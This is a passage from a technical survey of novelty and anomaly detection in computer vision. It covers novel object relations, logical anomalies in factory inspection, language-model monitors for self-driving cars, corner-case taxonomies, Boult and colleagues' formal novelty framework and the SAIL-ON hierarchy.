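| Wrong position | A car on the pavement | Where each object is |
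| Broken rule | Cars crossing while their light is red | Every condition in the rule |

A detector that looks at objects two at a time can miss a broken rule. Suppose a factory packs each box with exactly two of three items (a mug, a plate and a bowl) and uses the three possible pairs equally often. A box with all three items breaks the rule, but each pair in it appears in a third of the training boxes.

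### Why "unseen" can't be the test

With 100 object types and 50 relations, there are 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 ordered triples of object, relation and object. A training set of 10,000 photographs with ten labelled relations each contains at most 100,000 different triples, so at least four in five are missing from the set. Some of the missing triples are absurd, such as a road riding a bicycle, but others are ordinary scenes that nobody happened to photograph, such as a bicycle leaning against a bus stop. A detector that flagged every unseen triple would flag both kinds.

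Two objects can also fail to meet by chance. Suppose one appears in 100 of the 10,000 images and another in 200. If they appear independently, a given image shows both with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so chance predicts 2 joint images. The probability of finding none is

$$(1-0.0002)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-2}\approx 0.14$$

If two objects never appear together in a set of images, that is weak evidence that anything keeps them apart. One hundred object types form 4,950 pairs. Even if each pair were expected to appear together in 2 images by chance, about 670 pairs would appear together in none.

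The absence of images showing two objects together is much stronger evidence when both objects are common. If they appear in 1,000 and 2,000 of the images, we would expect 200 images to contain both by chance, and the probability of finding none is about $10^{-88}$. Something almost certainly keeps these objects apart. A detector should therefore compare the number of images in which a pair appears with the number expected by chance.

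A system that detects new relations by counting has to count the relations themselves, not just how often two objects appear together. Trucks and traffic lights often share a photograph because trucks stop at junctions, but the count for "traffic light on truck" is surprisingly low. A low count doesn't make a relation important, though. Snowploughs and ice-cream vans may never appear together because they work in different seasons, but a photograph of both would need no special response from the camera.

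### What a single label leaves out

For the road camera, "truck" is correct whether the traffic light stands behind the truck or lies on it. If the label depends only on the main object, then changing the relation changes the image but not the correct answer:

$$Y(a,r,b)=Y(a,r',b)$$

A classifier that only labels objects has no output that a new relation between them could make wrong. Its accuracy doesn't fall, however strange the scene is, and the training loss doesn't reward the network for representing the relation. A detector that looks for low confidence is unlikely to flag the scene, because the network's high confidence about the objects is justified.

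Some labels depend on the relation between objects. For example, a person riding a bicycle might count as "bicycle" and a person walking beside one as "pedestrian". Someone carrying a bicycle on one shoulder could then get the wrong label. An unusual setting can also make an object harder to recognize, as the ObjectNet experiments showed.

When the correct label doesn't depend on the relation between objects, the relation matters only if it affects what the system should do after labeling them. A change in the relation alone would change the right action for a car that obeys traffic lights, but not for a camera that only counts vehicles.

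### Logical anomalies in factory images

In factory inspection, the right action often depends on how the parts are arranged. A bag with the wrong screws has to come off the line even if every screw is perfect. *Beyond Dents and Scratches* (Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem and introduced MVTec LOCO, a dataset of 3,644 images of breakfast boxes, juice bottles, pushpins, screw bags and cable connectors. The machine-vision company MVTec offers the dataset for non-commercial use.

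The dataset separates structural anomalies, which are damage to a part, from logical anomalies, which are faults in the arrangement. *Normality Prior Guided Multi-Semantic Fusion Network for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists a damaged tangerine, a broken pushpin and a stained screw as structural anomalies, and missing banana chips, too many pushpins in a compartment and the wrong number of long and short screws as logical ones.

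Many damage detectors compare small patches of an image with patches from correct products. *Revisiting Deep Feature Reconstruction for Logical and Structural Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2024) explains that this fails for logical anomalies because each patch still looks normal and only the combination is wrong. If a bag contains one more long screw in place of a short one, every patch shows a piece of an ordinary screw.

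Averaging the patch features over the whole image doesn't solve the problem:

$$\bar h=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i$$

If someone swaps the fruit and the cereal in a breakfast box, the average feature $\bar h$ stays the same because the sum has the same terms in a different order. In a real network, each feature also depends on its surroundings, so the average may change slightly, but it is still a poor record of where things are.

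In *SALAD*, Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj (2025) therefore convert each image into a composition map, which replaces every pixel with the type of component it belongs to. The map keeps the number, shape, size and position of the components and discards their colour and texture. To make the maps without hand-drawn labels, they cluster the features of a pretrained network into six groups. They use a second pretrained network to outline the individual components, and assign each component to the group that covers most of it. They then train a small network to produce such maps directly from photographs.

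The training images show only correct products, so Fučka and colleagues create faulty maps. They copy a component in from another image, erase one and fill the gap with a neighbouring type, or paste in random patches of a component type. One network learns to restore the correct map, and another learns to mark what the first one changed. At test time, a large difference between a map and its restored version suggests that the arrangement is wrong.

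SALAD adds this composition score to two others. One comes from EfficientAD, an existing detector that works mainly on appearance. The other measures how far the average features of each component type lie from their usual values, using the Mahalanobis distance. The three scores have different scales, so Fučka and colleagues subtract the mean $\mu_b$ of each on ordinary images and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_b$:

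$$s(x)=\sum_{b=1}^{3}\frac{s_b(x)-\mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

They report the following AUROCs, with DRÆM, a 2021 detector that learns from artificial blemishes, for comparison:

| Method | Structural anomalies | Logical anomalies | Logical anomalies in screw bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRÆM | 0.876 | 0.720 | 0.562 |
| EfficientAD | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.581 |
| SALAD | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.939 |

The screw bags are an especially useful test because the screws have no fixed position, so a detector can't memorize one correct layout. EfficientAD detected damaged screws with an AUROC of 0.891 but performed close to chance when the wrong screws were in the bag.

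Removing parts of SALAD suggests that the two kinds of anomaly need different measurements. Without the composition score, the AUROC fell by 3.5 percentage points for logical anomalies and 1.0 for structural ones. Without the appearance score, it fell by 0.9 points for logical anomalies and 4.5 for structural ones. The first test probably understates the value of composition maps, because the score based on average features still uses them.

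These results come from an easier setting than a road. Fučka and colleagues train a separate model for each product, and each product has a much narrower range of correct arrangements than a street does.

Other systems take a written description of the correct arrangement. In *Towards Generic Anomaly Detection and Understanding* (2023), Cao, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V, an early model that accepts both images and text, that a breakfast box should hold two oranges and a peach on the left, cereal on the upper right, and nuts and banana slices on the lower right. They report that it could apply such rules and explain violations, but they mostly give examples rather than measure accuracy. *LogicAD* (2025) has a vision-language model describe the image, turns the description into logical statements and checks them with an automatic theorem prover. In the comparison by Fučka and colleagues, it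 scored 0.981 on pushpins but only 0.734 on cable connectors, where even DRÆM scored 0.854.

Later work has reduced the need for training images. *ObjectCore* (2026) needs only a few correct examples. It represents an image as a set of objects and pairs them one to one with the objects in the most similar example, so a missing or extra object has no partner. *Logical Anomaly Detection using Large Language Models* proposes a task in which a system receives only the written constraints, with no example images.

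### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar object

The parts of a single object can also be arranged in a new way. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that was trained on baskets and is shown a cup. Both have a body and a handle, so neither part is unfamiliar, but the handle is in a different place. The paper's detector, CoOD, computes separate scores for unfamiliar parts and unfamiliar arrangements.

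A language model first lists the visible parts of each known class. CoOD then locates those parts in the image, blurs everything around each one and checks how well it matches its description. The component-shift score multiplies the probability of the class by the average match of its $n$ parts:

$$\text{CSS}(x)=\max_y\;p(y\mid x)\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}p(\text{part}_j\mid x_j)$$

Despite its name, the score is high when the parts are familiar. If the class "basket" has a probability of 0.8 and its body and handle both match at 0.9, the score is 0.72. A bucket whose body matches at only 0.3 scores 0.48.

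The compositional-consistency score compares the arrangement with a selection of training images. CoOD picks a few points on each part and pairs them with similar points in a training image. It then looks for one transformation, such as a shift, rotation or stretch of the whole picture, that brings the pairs together. With $d_i$ for the distance that remains between the points of pair $i$ and $c_i$ for the similarity of their features, the score for $m$ pairs is

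$$\text{CCS}(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{-d_i^2}\,c_i$$

If four pairs each have a similarity of 0.9 and all line up, the score is 0.9. If the point on the handle remains 2 units from its partner, its term is multiplied by $e^{-4}\approx0.02$ and the score falls to about 0.68. A basket photographed from a moderately different angle should still score well, because one transformation can move all its parts together.

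Liu, Chang and colleagues tested CoOD on two sets of unfamiliar arrangements. For one, they regrouped ImageNet classes that share parts but arrange them differently. For the other, they had an image generator draw known objects with a part in an impossible position. These are the results for CoOD and two scores that use only the logits:

| Detector | ImageNet photographs, AUROC | FPR@95 | Generated images, AUROC | FPR@95 |
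|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.683 | 78.7% | 0.596 | 92.0% |
| Energy | 0.655 | 82.1% | 0.591 | 93.8% |
| CoOD | 0.754 | 66.7% | 0.942 | 46.4% |

The improvement on photographs is modest, and CoOD still accepted two-thirds of the unfamiliar objects at the usual threshold. The result on generated images looks much better, but the prompt asked for a "surreal industrial design prototype", so the images may also differ from photographs in style. Part of the result could therefore come from detecting style rather than new arrangements. CoOD is also slow, processing 1.5 images per second compared with 89 for a simple baseline on the same machine.

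The ImageNet test doesn't clearly separate novel relations from novel classes. A cup is a new arrangement of a basket's parts, but it's also an object with its own name. If the label set contains whole objects, a new arrangement of parts within one object can be a new class. But a new arrangement of whole objects usually has no name of its own, and the labels for those objects remain correct.

### Rules that the training data never break

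If a rule always holds in the training data, the data contains no violations for a network to learn from. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for rules supplied in advance. A typical rule is an implication, "if $A$ then $B$", which is false only when $A$ is true and $B$ is false. For a road camera, $A$ could be "there is a traffic light" and $B$ "a traffic light is on a pole".

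The simplest approach trains a network to estimate the probability of each condition and then treats them as independent:

$$P(\text{violation})=p_A\,(1-p_B)$$

If $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.8$, the probability of a violation is 0.18. This calculation works well when the conditions are nearly independent. On still images of simple coloured shapes, Ascárate and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.9995. The calculation works less well for events in videos, where one collision can make several conditions true together.

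A network could instead learn from its features whether the rule holds. But if every training image satisfies the rule, the network can avoid training errors by always outputting "satisfied". Ascárate and colleagues avoid this with chimera training, which combines features from different images. They might take the features for $A$ from a photograph of a junction, where there is a traffic light, and the features for $B$ from a photograph of an empty road, where no traffic light is on a pole. In the combined example $A$ is true and $B$ is false, so the correct output is "violated". Training therefore requires no photograph or drawing of a violation. At test time, both sets of features come from the same image.

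They compared the approaches by how well each detected violations of a given rule:

| Test set | Independent probabilities | Network trained without chimeras | Network trained with chimeras |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (videos of moving shapes) | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| OpenImages (photographs) | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.899 |
| VidOR (everyday videos) | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.724 |

The full method builds a complex rule from small networks, one for each "and", "or" or "if". A single network with chimera training scored almost as well, at 0.829, 0.893 and 0.708, so most of the improvement comes from the artificial violations. The separate networks are still useful because they show which part of a rule failed.

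A detector of this kind is only as good as its rules. One of the OpenImages rules requires any picture with a land vehicle to contain both a bicycle and a car. Chimera training detected violations with an AUROC of 0.989, but these violations include ordinary pictures, such as a photograph of a lone bus. Ascárate and colleagues warn that rules mined from data can encode spurious correlations and raise the anomaly scores of legitimate but underrepresented cases. They also state that an image can be anomalous under one rule and normal under another.

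### Traffic lights on trucks and stop signs on billboards

Nobody can write a rule for every arrangement of objects that might confuse a self-driving car. Language models learn a great deal about which things normally go together, so researchers have tried using them instead of a list of rules. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi and colleagues call such arrangements semantic anomalies. Their monitor gives a language model a list of the objects in view and prompts it to reason step by step about whether any of them could cause the car to make a mistake. They tested the monitor on a driving system and on a robot that handles objects, and report that its judgements generally agreed with human reasoning.

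This approach depends heavily on how the scene is described. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection? (2025)* describes earlier methods that gave a language model a "bag of objects", a list of what an object detector had found. The list "truck, traffic light, car" is the same whether the light is on the truck or on a pole behind it. To avoid losing this information, the paper uses vision-language models, which take the image itself as input, and tests them on real driving data.

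*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) used the driving scenes of Elhafsi and colleagues to test faster detectors that use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or an image. The method needed correct scene descriptions to work well, but those from an object detector contained too many errors. Text embeddings missed visual novelty altogether, while CLIP embeddings caused false alarms for scenes that looked new but were harmless. A small language model also had more trouble as the number of objects in the scene grew.

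Language models can give very different answers about the same scene. In one case from *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), three models gave confidences of 5%, 6% and 10% that a scene was anomalous, while a fourth gave 90%. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may give more similar answers. The paper also found that the wording of the description and the choice of objects in it strongly affected the result.

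A monitor also has to be fast enough. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a vision-language model that runs beside the main driving system and can hand over to a fail-safe when it detects an anomaly. The proposal allows half a second for each judgement, on the grounds that semantic anomalies develop over seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that half second. The design also prioritises avoiding false alarms, since each one could trigger the fail-safe needlessly.

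*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) uses a monitor to judge the car's response to a scene. Its examples include a stop sign printed on a billboard and brake lights on a video display, which the car can recognize correctly and still respond to badly. The monitor infers what the scene requires from a short video that doesn't reveal what the car did next, then checks whether the car's motion is compatible with that. If the car drives past the billboard without braking, the monitor has nothing to flag, however unusual the billboard is. The paper describes its evaluation as exploratory.

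### Does a novel relation reduce to covariate or semantic shift?

Engineers who work on self-driving cars call rare and difficult situations corner cases. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort them into five levels, which they order by how hard detection should be in theory:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead pixels, a leaf on the windscreen, glare at the end of a tunnel |
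| Domain | Snow, a first trip to a country that drives on the left |
| Object | A bear in the street |
| Scene | A fallen tree on the road, a car on the pavement, a demonstration |
| Scenario | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

Novel relations appear at the scene level, which covers known objects in unusual places or numbers. At the scenario level, the relation extends over time, so a single frame may look normal. To detect unusual numbers, Breitenstein and colleagues suggest finding each object, counting the members of each class and setting a threshold. For unusual places, they suggest giving the system prior information about where each class tends to appear. For scenarios, they suggest predicting the next frame and comparing it with what the camera records.

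Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that these levels reflect what people find difficult, not what a model has learned. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly. But Schmidt and colleagues point out that the existing BMW and Daimler systems that take over the driving under limited conditions operate only in traffic jams. They propose to replace the levels with two types based on the training data. In a covariate corner case, the whole image is improbable but its label is familiar:

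$$P(x)\approx0,\qquad P(y)>0$$

In a semantic corner case, the image as a whole looks familiar but part of it, $x_{\text{part}}$, shows something new:

$$P(x)>0,\qquad P(x_{\text{part}})\approx0,\qquad P(y)\approx0$$

They assign pixel and domain cases to the covariate type, and object and scene cases to the semantic type, but recognize that scene cases fit awkwardly. A model that has learned to associate objects with certain places may treat a misplaced object as an unknown one. If the model recognizes objects wherever they are, they don't consider the misplaced object a corner case.

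The truck with the traffic light doesn't meet Schmidt and colleagues' semantic definition, because "truck" and "traffic light" are both familiar labels and each part of the image resembles something in the training data. It might count as a covariate case, because the whole image is improbable, but they intend that type for changes that affect the entire picture, such as fog.

Their detectors would probably miss it too. The semantic detector flags regions whose class is uncertain, but the truck and the light can both be classified confidently. The covariate detector averages a network's features over the whole image, which discards most information about position, as in the breakfast box example. It separated street scenes in India from the photographs in Cityscapes, its training set, with an AUROC of 0.998. But their tests cover weather, places, sensor faults and unknown objects, not known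 objects in unusual arrangements.

Recognizing objects in any position is enough only if the task is just to name them. Logical anomalies are the best evidence that new relations between known objects otherwise remain a problem. For example, a system that correctly identifies every screw, wherever it lies, must still reject a bag that contains the wrong screws.

A new relation would count as semantic shift if the system's labels were triples, because "traffic light on truck" would then be a label it had never learned. But at least 400,000 of the 500,000 triples in the earlier example would also be new labels, including the bicycle against the bus stop, so the detector would still need a way to tell which unseen triples matter.

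Whether a new relation counts as a separate kind of novelty depends on the label set, as it does for new instances and new classes. It counts as separate for a system that labels objects one at a time. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, also lists relations separately from objects in its novelty hierarchy.

### Handling new combinations instead of flagging them

People understand most new combinations of familiar things without treating them as anomalies. Someone who has never seen a bicycle on a boat can still recognize the bicycle and tell that it is on a boat. This ability is called compositional generalization, and a system that had it could interpret many new relations correctly without flagging them.

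One approach is to learn the parts and the method of combining them separately. Ascárate and colleagues contrast their work with one such method, the Neural Algebra of Classifiers, which learns operations that assemble a classifier for a new expression from existing classifiers. With classifiers for "truck", "red" and "trailer", for example, it could build one for "red truck without a trailer" even if no training label had that form. Chimera training starts from a known rule, and the classifier only has to recognize when an image breaks it, so it doesn't need to build classifiers for new expressions.

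Training data may not determine how parts combine. Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop on a dry road and 60 metres on a wet one, and a truck needs 60 metres on a dry road. A system has no data on trucks on wet roads. If it assumes the effects add, the truck and the wet road contribute 20 metres each, and the answer is 80 metres. If it assumes they multiply, each increases the distance by half, and the answer is 90 metres. Both assumptions fit the three known cases exactly.

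Generalizing can also hide a relation that ought to be flagged. Suppose a model scores each triple by adding one number for the first object, one for the relation and one for the second object:

$$\log \hat p(a,r,b)=u_a+v_r+w_b$$

A model that adds one log probability each for the subject, relation and object has only 100 + 50 + 100 = 250 numbers to learn, and it covers all 500,000 triples. But adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the model treats the parts as independent. It gives "traffic light on truck" a fairly high probability whenever the parts are common, even if the combination never occurs. A system would need a compositional model to describe the scene and a separate record of which parts usually occur together to judge whether the description is unusual.

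Another option is to add the missing combinations to the training data. Schmidt and colleagues note that a situation stops being a corner case once the training set covers it. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) provides a way to produce such data for driving. Its ontology, a structured vocabulary of road users, actions, conditions and weather, can describe cases at every level of the scheme above. A designer writes a short script, and the software converts it into a scene that runs in a driving simulator. The designer can also import new three-dimensional objects, so a scene could include a truck carrying a traffic light. Bogdoll and colleagues hope that training on these scenes will make networks more robust, but they don't measure that effect in the paper.

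Simulation can't cover every combination either. With 100 object classes and 50 relations, a chain of three objects and two relations, such as a traffic light on a truck beside a bus, has $100^3\times50^2$, or 2.5 billion, possible forms. Designers have to choose which to simulate, and a network trained on those scenes still has to generalize to the rest.

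## Can one formal definition cover all four kinds?

Researchers measure perturbations using pixel values, new classes using a network's features, and new relations using a description of the scene. Boult and colleagues designed their framework to express all these measurements in the same terms. It applies to any agent, their term for a system that senses something and responds, from an image classifier to a game-playing program.

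The framework starts from cases on which people disagree. A change in the world may be obvious but irrelevant to the agent's task, or it may be invisible to the agent but ruin its performance. A sensor can also produce a strange input when nothing in the world has changed. The framework handles these cases by separating what is new in the world, what is new in the observation and what is new to the agent.

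### From the world to the label

The state of the world, $w$, lists only what someone considers relevant to the task. For the road camera, it might include every road user, their positions, the weather and the load on each truck.

The agent has no direct access to the world state $w$. A perceptual operator $P$ turns it into an observation, $x=P(w)$. For the camera, $P$ includes the lens, the sensor and any processing before the classifier, and $x$ is the photograph. Two streets that differ only in the cargo of a closed truck produce the same photograph.

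The agent combines the observation with its previous internal state $s_{t-1}$, enters a new state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$:

$$(s_t,a_t)=f_t(x_t,s_{t-1})$$

A classifier's action is the label it outputs. $N$ is the set of its internal states, if any, that mean "this is novel". A camera without a detector has no such state, so its $N$ is empty.

The experience $E_t$ lists the world states that the agent has met up to time $t$. For a classifier, these states can be the scenes in the training photographs. Boult and colleagues keep this list outside the agent because it records what the agent has met, whether or not the agent remembers it.

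Two dissimilarity functions compare a new state with an old one. $D_w$ compares the world states, and $D_o$ compares the observations they produce. Both depend on the task, so two different streets can have a dissimilarity of zero if their differences don't matter to the task. Boult and colleagues avoid the word "distance" because people's judgements of similarity don't follow the mathematical rules for distances. For example, the dissimilarity from $A$ to $B$ may differ from the dissimilarity from $B$ to $A$.

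The last component is regret, which measures how much worse an action turned out than the best one, $a^*$. With $\ell$ for the loss that an action causes,

$$R(x,a)=\ell(x,a)-\ell(x,a^*)$$

Observation regret compares the agent with the best possible agent given the same observation. World regret compares it with an oracle that knows the true state of the world. Suppose a kangaroo leaps out from behind a bus and a self-driving car hits it, for a loss of 1. If driving on was the best decision given the camera's images, the observation regret is 0. An oracle would have known about the kangaroo and braked, so the world regret is 1.

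### New to the world, the camera or the classifier

A new world state $\check w$ is a world novelty if it differs from every earlier state by more than a threshold $\delta_w$:

$$\min_{w\in E_{t-1}} D_w(w,\check w)>\delta_w$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three earlier scenes differ from the new one by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The new scene isn't novel, because the smallest difference, 0.2, is below the threshold, and one similar earlier scene is enough to rule out novelty.

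The definition of observation novelty has the same form but uses the dissimilarity between observations:

$$\min_{w\in E_{t-1}} D_o(w,\check w)>\delta_o$$

Agent novelty occurs when the agent itself registers something as new:

$$s_t\in N$$

Boult and colleagues also count it as agent novelty when the agent can't assign the input to any of its internal states. They don't count a wrong assignment, so when the camera confidently labels a kangaroo "pedestrian", there is no agent novelty, even if the kangaroo is new.

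These three conditions can occur in any combination, and Boult and colleagues name the most useful ones:

| Subtype | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | New to the world, the observation and the agent | A kangaroo crosses in full view and the detector flags it |
| Imperceptible | New to the world but not in the observation | A kangaroo stands hidden behind a bus |
| Faux | New in the observation or to the agent, but not to the world | A transmission fault scrambles a picture of an ordinary street |
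| Ignored | New to the world or in the observation, but not to the agent | The camera labels the kangaroo "pedestrian" |
| Managed | New to the world, with little or no regret | A vehicle counter correctly counts a truck with a traffic light in the back |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ greatly | The kangaroo leaps out from behind the bus |

The names overlap. For example, the hidden kangaroo that leaps out is both an imperceptible novelty and a nuisance novelty. Boult and colleagues' full table has 32 cells, because it combines three yes-or-no questions about novelty with two about regret. They advise test designers to avoid nuisance novelties or allow for them in the scoring. Otherwise, a test could penalize an agent for missing something that no agent could have detected from the same observation.

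### Changed gravity and a sideways push

Boult and colleagues tried the framework on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The world state includes gravity, the length of the pole, the force of each push and any other sideways force on the cart. The agent observes only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed.

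The ordinary distance between two lists of settings would depend on the units, so measuring the pole in centimetres instead of metres would change the result. Boult and colleagues compare what happens next instead. They take a state that the agent meets in the new world and an action that would have been best in the old one. They then calculate the next observation under each world's physics. The dissimilarity is the average squared difference between the two results:

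$$D_o(w,\check w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(x_{\text{next}}-\check x_{\text{next}})^2\big]$$

As a rough example, if the cart and pole moved as a single block of 1.1 kilograms, a push of 10 newtons for 0.02 seconds would add about 0.18 metres per second to its speed, and a push of 20 newtons would add about 0.36. The difference of 0.18 contributes $0.18^2$, or about 0.03, to the dissimilarity. Two runs in the same world have a dissimilarity of zero even if the pole starts at different angles.

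The near-optimal agent in the experiment chose each push by simulating one step ahead with the original world's settings, which it never updated. When gravity or the force of a push changed within reasonable limits, its simulations were wrong, but it still balanced the pole as well as before. A sideways force made it perform worse, and its performance fell further as that force increased.

Boult and colleagues explain that a sideways force directly affects which way the agent should push. A change in gravity apparently didn't alter the better direction in most cases. An agent that had to choose the exact strength of each push might not have done as well, so the result depends on both the task and the change.

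The CartPole experiment shows why the framework keeps novelty and harm separate. Stronger pushes increased the measured dissimilarity, so they were novel under a low enough threshold, but they caused no regret. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) instead treats novelties as changes that make an agent's plan fail, so the stronger pushes would not be novel under its definition.

### Four measures for the road camera

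To apply the definitions to the road camera, one has to choose dissimilarity functions and thresholds. The following are four possible choices, two for the world and two for the observation:

- **Objects:** the number of object types in the new scene that no earlier scene contained, with $\delta_w=0$.
- **Objects and relations:** the same number, plus the number of relations that no earlier scene contained, with $\delta_w=0$.
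- **Pixels:** the largest difference in any colour value between the new photograph and an earlier one, with $\delta_o=8/255$.
- **Features:** the Euclidean distance between the network's features for the two photographs, with $\delta_o=3$.

Suppose the network has only two features, one for car-like shapes and one for truck-like shapes. Suppose also that every earlier photograph shows either cars, with features (10, 2), or trucks, with features (2, 10). The altered hatchback has features (9, 11), the new car model (9, 3), the kangaroo (1, 1) and the truck with the traffic light (2, 9). The altered hatchback is $\sqrt{7^2+1^2}\approx7.1$ from the trucks and about 9.1 from the cars. We use the smaller distance, 7.1.

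| Input | Objects | Objects and relations | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photograph of a known hatchback | 0: not novel | 0: not novel | 4/255: not novel | 7.1: novel |
| New car model | 0: not novel | 0: not novel | about 0.9: novel | 1.4: not novel |
| Kangaroo on the road | 1: novel | 2: novel | about 0.9: novel | 9.1: novel |
| Traffic light on a truck | 0: not novel | 1: novel | about 0.9: novel | 1.0: not novel |

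The pixel and feature values are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the measure. The adversarial photograph is novel when measured by features, and because the street itself hasn't changed, it counts as a faux novelty. It isn't novel when measured by pixels, even if the camera now outputs "truck". The framework allows for this too, because its table includes cases with regret but no novelty.

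An attacker who knew the feature measure could search for a different perturbation that moved the hatchback's features to (2, 10). With that change, the hatchback would not be new under any of the four measures. The kangaroo's result is no more secure, because the kangaroo would have counted as familiar if the earlier photographs had included pedestrians with features near (1, 1).

The pixel measure marks the new car as novel, as it would almost any new photograph. With a higher threshold, it would accept more ordinary photographs as familiar, but it would also accept more photographs of kangaroos.

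The traffic light on the truck counts as a world novelty only if the description of the world includes relations. The new car model would be a world novelty if the description recorded makes and models. Whoever writes the description chooses whether to include these details, and that choice doesn't change the street or the photograph.

For a car that obeys traffic lights, the measure of objects and relations is the most useful, since it flags the kangaroo and the traffic light and not the other two. But it would also flag a bicycle leaning against a bus stop if no earlier scene contained one. It requires a correct list of every object and relation in the street, which the camera doesn't provide.

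What counts as a world novelty also depends on where one draws the line between the world and the sensor. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), the conference version of Boult and colleagues' framework, stores changes to the agent's hardware in the world state. A faulty sensor could then be a world novelty, provided that $D_w$ takes the sensor into account.

### Applying the framework to handwriting

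*Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) applied the framework to a task with real images. The agent transcribes a handwritten page, identifies the writer and recognizes the page's overall appearance, such as blur or an antique look. The world consists of pages. The perceptual operator is a camera or scanner, and may also extract features from the image.

The researchers solved the problem of the oracle by using labelled datasets. The labels record each page's text, writer and appearance, so the researchers can determine whether any of these is new. The agent has to estimate this from its training. World regret for transcription can be the share of characters the agent gets wrong. For identifying writers and appearances, the researchers use a score that is near 1 for perfect answers and near 0 for poor ones, so a low score means high regret.

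Novelty here depends on the task. If an unknown person copies a familiar sentence in familiar letters, the page is novel for identifying the writer but not for transcription. If a known writer uses a symbol the agent has never seen, the page is novel for transcription.

The subtypes carry over fairly well. A page's microscopic composition or ownership history can be new, but these novelties are imperceptible because a camera can't capture them. Noise from the scanner can create a faux novelty. A new language written in known characters is a managed novelty if the agent still transcribes the characters correctly. Prijatelj and colleagues' example of a nuisance novelty is a stain that the agent keeps mistaking for a character.

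Prijatelj and colleagues, however, treat the agent's state as the label it predicts and declare observation novelty and agent novelty equivalent in their application. An ordinary image classifier has little internal state apart from its features and its answer, so other applications to classification may also fail to distinguish the two.

Their baseline agent combined a transcription network with a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs. After more than 55,000 tests, they concluded that the approach was feasible but still well short of human reading. The experiments show that researchers can apply the framework when they have labels for everything they want to call new, but not that the framework helped the agent detect novelty.

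A 2024 book edited by two of the framework's creators extends the approach. In it, Boult and colleagues present separate theories for two versions of CartPole, image classification, handwriting, text and the board game Monopoly, each with its own dissimilarity and regret functions. The applications share a list of items to fill in, but the definition of novelty changes from one to the next.

### The SAIL-ON hierarchy

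The book came out of a working group in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which also produced a list of eight levels of novelty. While the framework asks where something is new, the levels describe what is new. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, give the definitions, to which the last column adds examples from the road:

| Level | What is new | Example |
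|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that don't act by choice | A sofa in the road |
| 2. Agents | Things that act by choice | A kangaroo |
| 3. Actions | What other agents do | A cyclist riding backwards |
| 4. Relations | Static relations between several things | A traffic light lying on a truck |
| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | One car pushing another |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everything | Traffic switches to the other side of the road |
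| 7. Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | Drivers try to block a junction |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent directly causes by choice | A landslide |

The kangaroo belongs to level 2 and the traffic light on the truck to level 4. A new class can belong to level 1 or level 2, depending on whether it acts by choice. The new car model may have no level, since it is another example of a known class. But the definitions also include new attributes, so if its shape counts as one, the car belongs to level 1, or perhaps to level 2 if one treats the car and its driver as a single agent.

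The perturbed hatchback doesn't clearly fit any of the levels, because they describe the world and only the photograph has changed. The corner-case levels for self-driving cars, by contrast, start with faults in individual pixels.

A novelty's level doesn't measure how hard it is to detect. A kangaroo at level 2 may be much harder for a particular network to detect than a landslide at level 8. Participants in the programme added grades of easy, medium and hard within the levels.

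The hierarchy began as an informal list. An earlier version had nine types, including "capabilities" and "context", which are not among the later eight. In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) offer formal tests for the eight categories and accept that some users of the hierarchy may reasonably disagree with them. Researchers have still found the hierarchy useful. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, presents several formal and informal definitions of novelty, then organizes its own work by the hierarchy.

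### Recognizing novelties or generating them

Langley's *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019) proposes a different kind of theory, which starts with a description of an environment and defines novelties as transformations of it. A transformation might reverse the ocean currents around an underwater vehicle, add a species of predator, introduce hailstorms or change the rules of a race. A full theory would have a formal language for such changes, which researchers could use to move from one possible world to another.

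This makes experiments easier to design. A researcher can introduce a change at a known time and plot the agent's performance before and after it. A definition that can only be used to recognize novelties doesn't show the researcher how to produce them. Langley expects an agent that adapts to perform worse after each change and then recover, which produces a scalloped curve.

Boult and colleagues call their definitions implicit. The equation $x^2+y^2=1$ implicitly defines a circle because one can test whether any given point satisfies it, even without a procedure for drawing the circle. Similarly, $D_w$ and $\delta_w$ let one test whether a given state is novel without generating any novel states.

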